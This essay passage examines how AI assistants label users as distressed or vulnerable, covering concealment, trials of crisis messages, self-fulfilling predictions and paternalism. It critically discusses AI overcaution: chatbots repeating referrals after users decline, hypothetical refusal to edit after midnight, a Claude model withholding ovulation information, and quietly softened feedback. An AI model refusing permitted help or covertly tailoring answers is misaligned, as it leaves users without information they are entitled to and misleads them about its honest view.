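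Cen and colleagues use a simple model to distinguish naive users from strategic ones. At each step *t*, the system shows the user something, *Z*ₜ, and she responds with a behaviour, *B*ₜ, which gives her a payoff *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ). A naive user chooses the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user believes that what she does now affects what the system shows her later, so she chooses the way of behaving that she expects to give the largest total payoff, *U*(*B*₁, *Z*₁) + … + *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ), over all the steps to come. Her belief can change her behaviour even if it is quite wrong.

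The same reasoning applies to distress, though nobody has tested it there. Suppose the doctoral student would get some relief, *r*, from writing that she wants to disappear. She expects the assistant to flag her with probability *p*, and a flag would do her some harm, *c*, through unwanted messages, lost help with her thesis or alarmed relatives. If *pc* is greater than *r*, she writes "long day" instead. The harm grows the longer she expects the assistant to remember, so a safety note that lasts for weeks gives her more reason to keep quiet than a banner that disappears with the chat.

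Some people in acute distress clearly do think about consequences, though they may weigh them less coolly. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About one in five said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of these respondents had a husband with Alzheimer's, who would have had nobody else to look after him if the respondent went into hospital. The disabled woman in the Tang interviews avoided the American crisis line, 988, because it had once checked her location and because a call can lead to a police visit.

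Part of a chatbot's appeal for some people is that they can tell it something without anyone acting on it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which a virtual human on a screen conducted a clinical screening interview. Participants who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more intensely, than participants who believed they were interacting with a person. An assistant could lose some of this advantage once users know that it may pass a conversation to human reviewers or alert a relative.

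Users can disguise a question about themselves by asking it in the third person. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* was worried about her own diagnosis and asked ChatGPT how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. She may not have been hiding anything, since people also phrase searches this way, but an assistant that took the question literally would have inferred nothing about her.

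Users can also leave, as the woman with the prayer did when she moved to Gemini. It couldn't go as deep as she wanted, but it could "at least" guide her somehow. Leaving doesn't make a user any safer, but it does reduce the number of distressed users in the original provider's figures.

None of these studies compared what the same people told an assistant before and after a crisis message. The closest parallels involve human clinicians. One clinician's clients resolve to tell her nothing after she escalates a suicide risk, and *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes women who stopped looking for help after doctors were dismissive or judgmental. Both are consistent with modified labelling theory, in which people who expect rejection become secretive. But a therapist can try to repair the relationship the following week, and one professional doubted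 that an AI could.

### The people who drop out of sight

The people with the most to report also have the most to fear from reporting it, so concealment probably does more damage to a detection system than the loss of sensitivity it would cause if everyone were equally likely to hide. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies offered crisis resources or a human, and three kept the conversation going. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first set from that of the second, so a positive score meant a preference for resources or a human.

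Average preference for a referral was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The people in most danger were therefore close to neutral about a referral on average. The whole sample was divided on immediate connection to a human, which 22 percent ranked first and 25 percent ranked last.

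About 16 percent of the participants had no support other than AI, so they would have no one else to tell if they stopped confiding in the assistant. Of this group, 70 percent had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

The made-up classifier from earlier, which caught 90 of 100 suicidal users with a precision of about 8 percent, shows how such a loss could look like progress. If 40 of the 100 learn to write in words it ignores, it still catches nine in ten of the remaining 60, which is 54 people. If half of the 999 people it wrongly flagged also learn which phrases to avoid, because they are tired of hotline numbers, precision rises to nearly 10 percent and complaints fall by half. But the system now misses 46 people in danger, up from ten, and the flagged conversations would not reveal the increase.

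### What happens when the user says no

A user has less reason to hide if she can decline a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond to refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined up to ten referrals with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history.

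Every chatbot referred the user to outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals.

The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply until the subject changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash did the reverse, and after the subject changed, it asked about safety in fewer than 1 percent of its replies. The chatbots that dropped the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. This may keep a frightened person talking, but it may also discourage them from talking to anyone else.

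Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 included a question about what was stopping them. A carer who can't go into hospital and a student who was only tired would therefore have got much the same message repeatedly. But real people often explain why they refuse, and the scripted user never did. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the ChatGPT or Gemini apps may behave differently.

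### Do crisis messages get people to help?

The annoyance might be worth it if the messages worked, but the evidence on messages that only refer people elsewhere is discouraging. None of the 53 people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, all of whom had turned to AI in a crisis, reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant became frustrated and went to sleep. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most people who had received suggestions to seek professional or crisis support approved of them, but those who received them more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. The German DISCOVER trial also found no such effect from its message about depression.

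Conversations with AI may still lead people to get help in other ways. After the crisis they described, 60 percent of the 53 took some constructive step, such as using a coping technique, seeing a professional or talking to a friend. Some would no doubt have done this anyway, and there was no comparison group to show how many. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The suggestions may have helped, or chatbots may suggest friends mainly to users who have mentioned some.

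A randomised trial gives better grounds for hope. Koko is an online service where people post about their troubles and strangers help them to see things differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts its classifiers, sometimes with human moderators, had flagged as a possible crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. A random half then got an extra step:

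1. A chatbot asked how likely they were to use the services, beginning with "Be honest".
2. Those who said they were very likely, about a fifth, went on as usual.
3. The rest could choose from a menu of reasons for not wanting to. The most common were "I just want to chat" and not wanting the police called.
4. The chatbot acknowledged the concern and gave a short answer to it, for example that calls lead to an emergency visit in less than 1 percent of cases.

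Among the 41 percent who answered the follow-up some hours later, 48.9 percent of those who got the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8 percent of those who saw only the list. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a service, the shares are 20.5 and 16.1 percent, or one more person using a service for about every 23 given the extra step. The results rely on self-reports, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. Both groups were flagged and shown the list, so the trial can't show whether flagging people is better than leaving them alone.

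A Dutch trial modelled on this one had a less encouraging result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had severe suicidal thoughts, according to a self-test on the helpline's website, and little intention of contacting the helpline. They asked everyone why they were unlikely to make contact. Half then read a message that addressed their own reason, and half read the usual advice. Of those who read the tailored message, 33.1 percent clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7 percent of the others. Those who read the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely than the others to get in touch later, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did.

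The two results may be compatible. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say how likely they were to call and what was putting them off, whereas in the Koko trial only the treated group did. About a third of both Dutch groups clicked through, while normally fewer than a tenth of people who take the self-test go on to the contact page. Asking people these questions may have more effect than responding to what they say, a possibility Jaroszewski and colleagues also raise. But the Dutch participants had volunteered for a study, and its last screen offered them only "exit" or "helpline", which could also explain the higher rate.

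The Koko trial also gives reason to doubt users who reject a flag. Of the 1,580 people the chatbot contacted, 281 replied that they weren't in crisis and the system had misread them. Among those 281, 40.7 percent of the people who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service, about the same share as among everyone else. Some may have denied a real crisis because they were afraid of the police, and others may have clicked on a link out of curiosity. The chatbot's message may also have caused distress in some people who had been fine.

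## How can a correct label be told apart from one that made itself true?

If an assistant flags someone as at risk and she is at risk a month later, the flag may have been right, or it may have helped to cause what it described. These two possibilities can be told apart for a large group, but usually not for a single person. Counting how often the flags turn out to be right is not enough to distinguish them.

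Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 (1 percent) are at risk. Its classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990,000. It flags 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, a precision of 15.4 percent. A month later, the provider checks how everyone is doing. The table shows what it would find in three cases: the flag has no effect, it pushes 10 percent of the wrongly flagged people into danger, or it helps half of the correctly flagged people out of danger.

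| After a month | No effect | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 10,000 | 14,950 | 5,500 |
| Flagged users at risk | 9,000 | 13,950 | 4,500 |
| Measured precision | 15.4% | 23.8% | 7.7% |
| Share of at-risk users who had a flag | 90% | 93.3% | 81.8% |

The classifier looks better on both measures in the harmful case, although 4,950 more people are in danger, and worse in the helpful case, although 4,500 people have recovered. A provider that had decided to accept 15 percent precision would conclude from the harmful case that it could flag more people.

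Both effects can also happen at once. Suppose *T* people are flagged correctly and *F* wrongly, and the flag then helps a share *h* of the first group out of the category and draws a share *d* of the second group into it. Measured precision is then (*T*(1 − *h*) + *Fd*) / (*T* + *F*). If the flag helps half of the 9,000 and draws in 4,500 of the 49,500, precision stays at 15.4 percent. The provider would see no change in precision, although half of the flagged people now in danger were not in danger a month ago.

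### Models that shape their own data

This arithmetic covers one round. The theory of performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*, deals with repeated retraining. It uses these symbols:

- *θ* (theta) is the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A different *θ* means a different model.
- *Z* = (*X*, *Y*) is one person's data. *X* is what the model can see, such as messages, and *Y* is the outcome it predicts, such as distress a month later.
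- ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model is about that person.
- *D* is the distribution of *Z*, meaning how common each combination of data and outcome is.
- *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results when model *θ* is in use.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest *risk*, which is its average loss when *Z* comes from a fixed *D*. *Performative risk* is the average loss when *Z* comes from the distribution that the model itself produces:

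PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

E stands for the average. Because *θ* appears in both the loss and the distribution, a model can lower its performative risk either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, but I will use invented users. Half write mostly at night and half by day. With no model in use, 70 percent of the night users and 30 percent of the day users are in distress a month later. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50 percent, the real rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction.

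A model trained on the old data predicts a 70 percent rate of distress for night users. Once it is in use, their actual rate rises to 74 percent. Retraining produces a model that predicts 74 percent, which raises the rate to 74.8, and so on until the predicted and actual rates are both 75 percent. The final model is *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. Its predictions are exactly right on average, but it has raised the night users' rate of distress by five points.

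The *performatively optimal* model, the one with the lowest performative risk, differs from the stable model. It predicts 83 percent for night users, whose real rate is then about 77 percent. Despite this exaggeration, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions push the two groups' rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when rates are closer to 0 or 100 percent. In the paper's notation, the stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), where *μ* is the original departure from 50 percent (0.2 here) and *ε* is the strength of the feedback (also 0.2).

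We can't tell from either property whether the users are better off. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, but it defines performative risk as the loss to the decision-maker, which includes a user's distress only if someone writes it in.

Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable model. Perdomo and his co-authors prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and small changes to the model have only small effects on people. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews ways to steady the process, such as limiting how much each retraining can change the model. It warns that seeking stability can increase bias, and describes a variant that protects underrepresented groups.

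The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which is doubtful for an assistant. A crisis message may affect people differently in its second year, when many users have read about it and some have learned to avoid it.

### Accurate, and harmful

A model's apparent accuracy can be misleading even after a single deployment with no retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner,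 as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model separates them better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure this separation with the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to a random person who won't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy. This harm occurs only if the new policy takes a treatment away from a group that the treatment was helping or gives it to a group that it hurts.

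A rise in AUC can be good or bad, depending on what people received before. The next table restates the results with assistant responses in place of medical treatments.

| Response | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message for users predicted to do badly | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Crisis message for users predicted to do badly | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
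| Full explanations for users predicted to do well | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Full explanations for users predicted to do well | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row describes both the radiotherapy case and the "beginner" label. If an assistant used to explain regression fully to everyone and now does so only for users it takes to be advanced, it is a bad sign when it gets better at predicting who will struggle.

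Calibration, another common check, does no better. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after deployment, then it made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. A provider that boasts that its risk scores have stayed accurate since launch may be reporting that its response does nothing. (The stable model in the example of the night users escapes this result because it is calibrated only on the new data.)

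These results hold in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature, a treatment that everyone or no one got before deployment, and no change in how common the feature is after deployment. In simulations of that setting, harmful models with a rising AUC occurred at ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with gains of more than 0.1. But if a classifier reads messages, the feature's frequency no longer stays fixed once users change what they write. The setting also treats everyone with the same feature alike, so it can't reveal a flag that helps some of the people who wrote "I'm done" and harms others. The table is therefore more useful as a warning against taking accuracy figures at face value than as a way to diagnose a real system.

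### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores and family income, to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. School staff could see whether the system had labelled a pupil low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the records of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 percent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high risk. The system's AUC was 0.80, which means that if one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't were picked at random, there was about an 80 percent chance that the system had given the graduate the higher estimate.

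A label that made teachers give up on pupils could have produced the same figures. The paper argues that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, because its purpose is to get the pupil help. To find out what effect the label had, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the system's cut-off. The system labelled pupils high risk if their score, after an adjustment for error, was just below 0.785, and moderate risk if it was just above. As in the Texas study of defendants who avoided a criminal record, a sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label.

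Among 1,888 pupils very close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The warnings may therefore have helped a little or not at all. If the high-risk label had been self-fulfilling and had lowered these pupils' graduation rate by five or ten points, the study would probably have shown it, since the interval for that label extends down only to −2.

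The result applies only to pupils near the cutoff, so a pupil with a score of 0.3 might have had a quite different experience. Schools also award the diplomas, so staff who had seen a pupil's label could have been more or less lenient with that pupil.

The scores were also much too low. White pupils with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80 percent of the time. Warnings that worked would cause this kind of error, but a benefit of five points can't explain a gap of 45, so most of the gap must come from the model. Non-white pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils at equal risk.

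*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what the schools did. The small effect could therefore mean that help doesn't work, or that few pupils got any.

Some former pupils disliked the idea of the system. Kennise Perry thinks her schools probably considered her high risk. She told The Markup, for *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), that people who cared about her had given her a second chance, whereas with such a list "you're already labeling them". She objects to labelling pupils at all, and graduation rates can't settle that objection. Perdomo and colleagues also found that labelling individuals may be unnecessary. Choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district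 would have directed help about as well, and a tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago police put 426 people on a list of those most likely to be involved in gun violence. The model predicted who would be a *victim* of homicide by counting how often someone had been arrested with a person who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a person. Commanders got little guidance on how to use the list, and most told their officers to make contact with the people on it.

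Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with people who weren't. The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers gave more weight to unlisted people with similar arrest records, ages and risk scores. Over the following year, listed people were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. They had more contact with the police, and they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

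That last figure could mean that the list drove people to violence, or that it drew detectives' attention to them. It is based on nine arrests among the listed people, against five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. The police told them that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. The extra contact with patrol officers didn't account for the arrests, and no other measure of violence rose. However, only five of the nine arrests had a recorded shooting date, and the researchers don't rule out that the list drove people to violence.

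If they are right, the label confirmed itself without changing anyone's behaviour. It changed who got caught.

The police later cited arrests as proof that the list worked. By 2016, with a newer algorithm and a longer list, they said it included 80 percent of the people arrested in connection with shootings and three out of four shooting victims, according to Chicago magazine. The figure for victims is the better evidence, because officers don't choose who gets shot. The list may have influenced whom they investigated, which would have raised the share of arrested people who were on it.

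People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered within the year as Chicagoans with no criminal record, but 99.3 percent of them were not murdered. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

### Withholding the response at random

The most direct way to tell a correct label from a self-fulfilling one is to keep scoring everybody but act on only a random selection of the scores. In the invented example, the provider would randomly split the 58,500 flagged users into two halves of 29,250 and send the message to one half. In the half that gets no message, about 4,500 people are at risk a month later. Since the message can't have affected them, this gives the classifier's true precision of 15.4 percent. The difference between the halves shows the message's effect. In the half that gets the message, about 6,975 people are at risk if it harms people as in the first table,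 and about 2,250 if it helps them.

If the message helps some people and harms as many others, each half will contain about 4,500 people at risk. To detect this, researchers have to find out independently who was at risk at the start and follow those people separately from the false positives. The German DISCOVER trial, which randomised a message about depression, could do this because interviewers also made diagnoses.

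A "beginner" label is a good candidate for such an experiment because a wrong answer does little damage. The provider could delete the label from a random half of the accounts that have it and give both halves the same short test a month later. It should randomise whole accounts rather than single messages, because a thin explanation one day changes what a user asks the next. The provider could separately randomise which users are told about the label. If the label affects users only through how the assistant treats them, they should change when the assistant acts on it, whether or not they know about it. If they change when they are told and the assistant does not act on the label, it affects them through how they see themselves.

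Randomising individuals can fail if users influence each other, for instance by sharing tips on which words set off a crisis message. For medicine, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend *cluster* trials, which randomly select the care-givers who get access to a model. For an assistant, the clusters could be universities or towns.

Such a comparison is needed even when the help is well meant. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire, in *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*. Some were offered systematic follow-up, some were offered coach-supported online training in skills for handling emotions, and the rest continued with their usual care. The follow-up didn't reduce self-harm. Patients offered the training had a significantly higher risk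 of self-harm than those who continued with usual care, as the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory reported in *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

On a broader definition of self-harm, the increase could have been due to chance, so the training may not have been dangerous. But without the usual-care group, nobody would have had reason to suspect the training. A rise in self-harm among the patients the questionnaire picked out would have made the questionnaire look more accurate.

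### Just above and just below the line

A provider that can't withhold a response at random can still use the Wisconsin researchers' method, as long as a numerical score and a fixed cut-off decide who gets the response. It has to keep the scores of people it did not flag, and it needs a great many users. Only 1,888 of Wisconsin's 215,000 pupils were close enough to the upper cut-off to be useful. The method fails if users can work out where the cut-off is and word their messages to score below it. It also doesn't work for an assistant that forms a general impression of someone and adjusts its tone by degrees.

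The US veterans' health service runs a programme called REACH VET, which scores patients for suicide risk and offers extra care to the top 0.1 percent. Comparing these patients before and after they enter the programme would be misleading, because they are selected at a particularly bad time and many would improve anyway (*regression to the mean*). *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* therefore also looked at patients just below the threshold, in the top 0.3 to 0.1 percent, and at the same two groups in the years before the programme began. It found fewer non-fatal suicide attempts among patients in the programme.

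Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, made a similar comparison for deaths. After a year, flagged patients' risk of suicide, relative to the other groups, was 1.25 times the level expected without the programme (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67). After two years it was 0.92 times that level (0.68 to 1.24). Neither result differs reliably from no effect. They calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference over a year.

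Accuracy figures are even less useful here than in the invented example. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025) reports that the model's precision for death by suicide is 0.05 percent, or one flagged patient in 2,000. If the programme caused one extra suicide for every 2,000 patients it flagged, the model's precision would double.

### Outcomes that the flag can't influence

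All of these designs need a measure of how people are doing that doesn't depend on the flag. Dent and colleagues used death certificates, which are about as independent as a measure can be. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the protocol for the trial of 18,882 outpatients, combined official death records with hospital and insurance records of self-inflicted injuries. The injury records are slightly less independent, because a patient who is in touch with a care manager may be more likely to go to hospital after hurting herself, and so to appear in the data.

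The most convenient measures for an assistant, such as the number of later flags, are the worst, because they depend on how the assistant reads the user and on what she is still willing to write. Researchers who study self-injury by phone have the same problem. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants every time they report hurting themselves may discourage them from reporting it. Questionnaires are better, but a label can affect them too, since people who have just been told that they carry a "depression gene" remember more symptoms.

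A sounder approach would be to survey users outside the product, including those who have left it, without mentioning the flag. In the doctoral student's case, her supervisor could assess the chapter without knowing how the assistant had classified her. Someone who can't see the label could also grade her messages from before and after it was applied, to find out whether she has changed or only the assistant's reading of her has.

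### Limits when the risk is suicide

None of this would justify withholding help from someone who has told an assistant that she plans to kill herself tonight. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of clinicians, researchers, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal how studies should respond to participants in danger. The panel agreed that an automated message is enough for people at low or moderate risk, but 94 percent of the panel wanted the research team to contact people at high risk directly. The same share wanted a response to imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72 percent wanted it within 12. The panel split evenly on whether to ask the police for a welfare check.

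Their guidance is for research teams that have participants' phone numbers, which an assistant's provider may not have. But it suggests how a trial could treat ambiguous and explicit messages differently. For ambiguous messages, such as "I'm done" at 2 a.m., a provider could randomise whether the assistant asks a question, shows a hotline number or carries on with the chapter while keeping the number visible on the page. For explicit statements of intent, everyone should get help, and the provider could randomise only what is added to it, as the Koko trial did. Under this rule, trials can never show whether the people in most danger are better off with a crisis message than without one.

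Consent is harder to arrange. Researchers in the outpatient trial never contacted patients assigned to usual care, so that the study wouldn't affect them. Nock's panel wanted participants to be told what monitoring and intervention a study might involve, but some members feared that knowing the details would undermine the study. The same dilemma would arise with an assistant, because a user who learns exactly what sets off a flag may stop writing it.

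Providers could learn something without running a trial, because they adjust their thresholds from time to time. Users whose scores fall between the old and new cut-offs would get the response in some months but not in others. Comparing those months directly would mix up the effect of the response with everything else that changed, such as exams or a celebrity's death. Subtracting the change among users with slightly lower scores, as the studies of veterans did, would remove much of that problem. Providers would have to record every change of threshold and follow up people they never flagged.

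## When is acting on such a label paternalistic, and when is it justified?

Evidence that a response to a flag helps people doesn't establish that a provider is entitled to impose it. Suppose a trial found that students sleep better if their assistant refuses to edit their work after midnight. A doctoral student with a chapter due at 9 a.m. could accept that finding and still object that she should decide when to go to bed.

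The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that interfering with someone without their consent is paternalistic only if the aim is to make that person better off. On this view, blocking a user who threatens a neighbour isn't paternalistic, because the aim is to protect the neighbour. A user whom an assistant wrongly treats as dangerous to others can therefore complain of unfair suspicion, but not of paternalism.

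John Stuart Mill thought that a bystander could seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg built a theory around such cases in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* permits interference when a choice isn't informed and voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* would permit holding the man back even after he had said that he knew the bridge was unsafe and meant to cross it. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't chosen.

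Feinberg thought that the riskier and less reversible an act is, the more voluntary the choice has to be. Someone can stay up all night on a whim, but a decision to die requires much better evidence that the person is informed, settled and not in a temporary crisis. Dworkin similarly thought a compulsory delay might be justified before decisions people make under extreme pressure, such as suicide.

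An assistant can do what the bystander does by asking the student, "Are you finished for the night, or are you thinking of killing yourself?" She can answer in a few seconds. If she says she is only tired, and nothing else she has written suggests otherwise, a soft paternalist has no further reason to refuse to edit.

A user who is correctly flagged as being in danger may still be able to decide what to do about it. Someone who is the only carer for a sick husband, like one of the survey respondents who turned to AI, can competently weigh the downsides of going into hospital even while she is having suicidal thoughts.

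### Four things an assistant can do

Offering a helpline number is the easiest response to defend, because it gives the user another option without removing any. It becomes pressure if the assistant keeps offering the number after the user has declined, and more so if the assistant won't talk about anything else.

A change of tone can be harder to justify than a refusal, even though it looks milder. If the assistant tells a student, "I'll go easy on the criticism tonight unless you'd rather I didn't," she can object. If it softens its comments without telling her, she may take them as its honest opinion of her chapter. An assistant can be kinder without misleading her if it still tells her everything that is wrong with the argument.

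Withholding information can be soft paternalism if it is temporary and the information could kill someone. If a user who has just written about wanting to die asks how much of a medicine is fatal, refusing may get them through a crisis that would pass. If the assistant guessed wrong and the user is a pharmacology student, they have to look the answer up in a textbook. But soft paternalism is meant to ensure that choices are informed, so it doesn't justify keeping people ignorant of facts they need. When a 2024 Claude model declined to tell a less educated user about ovulation, it left that user less able to make decisions about their own body.

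When an assistant openly refuses a request, the provider can fairly say that it isn't interfering with the user, since she can look elsewhere. That defence doesn't apply when the assistant gives an incomplete answer that she takes to be complete, because she won't know there is anything more to look for.

Alerting a third party is the most serious of the four, because nobody can undo the disclosure. Without the user's consent, it requires good evidence of grave and imminent danger. OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme gets consent in advance. Dworkin's example of such consent is Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. The user has more freedom, since she can remove the contact at any time. Alerts to parents don't require the teenager's consent to each message. They rest on the common view that children need more protection from their own choices, but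 that view doesn't justify alerting a parent who is the source of the danger.

### Why "vulnerable" is a troublesome category

Whether any of these acts is justified depends on the person's situation at the time, which the phrase "vulnerable user" tends to hide. DiPaola and Calo point out in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that the law usually defines vulnerability by membership in a group. They imagine an adult man who has started drinking after a trauma. He may often be easy to exploit, but he belongs to no protected group, so no special safeguards apply if he becomes attached to a chatbot.

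The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers and isn't a label. In her example, being a woman doesn't by itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that denies reproductive rights adds a layer, and being poor there adds another. Different measures can remove different layers. The doctoral student's layers might include lack of sleep, an overbearing supervisor, few friends nearby and an assistant that agrees with everything she writes. The provider could remove the last layer for all its users without classifying her.

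The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish vulnerability that comes with having a human body from vulnerability that circumstances create. They also describe *pathogenic* vulnerability, which includes cases where an attempt to protect people makes them worse off or exposes them to a new danger.

A measure meant to protect children on Replika, an AI companion app, harmed adults whom nobody had classified as vulnerable. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop collecting Italian users' data, partly because minors were receiving inappropriate messages. Apparently in response, Luka ended erotic conversation for everyone. DiPaola and Calo report that some adults who had formed romantic attachments were so distressed that Replika posted information about suicide prevention. Luka later restored the feature for users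 who had come to rely on it.

Luna's approach also has a drawback, because judging someone's layers of vulnerability means knowing about their sleep, money and friends, which are harder to check than their age. A provider that replaced the label "vulnerable" with a running estimate of each user's circumstances would treat people less crudely, but it would have to infer much more about them.

### Whether to believe the user

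A soft paternalist who asks a question also has to decide whether to believe the answer. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines *testimonial injustice* as a hearer giving someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice. In her example from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an Alabama jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. Innocent mistakes about someone's honesty don't count as testimonial injustice, and neither does doubting someone for a good reason.

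On this account, some of an assistant's doubts are worse than others. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues note in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that chatbots can pick up prejudices from their training text, including stigma about mental illness. A model that discounts a user's account of her own knowledge because of her schooling or nationality comes close to Fricker's case, even if it feels no contempt. Doubting a user who says "I'm fine" just after describing a plan to die is different, because people in danger sometimes deny it.

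In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) criticize safeguards that discourage people from treating AI systems as human-like or from having long, personal conversations with them. They argue that regulators, companies and clinicians presume such users are confused, and haven't earned the authority to overrule what people report about their own experience. They write that many neurodivergent users understand what an AI is and find that it suits how they think.

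Their argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions treat sustained, personal use of AI as a sign of poor judgement.
2. When users object, institutions take the objection as a further symptom.
3. Users stop talking about this kind of use, and design choices make it harder.
4. The use becomes rare, and its rarity then counts as proof that it was never warranted.

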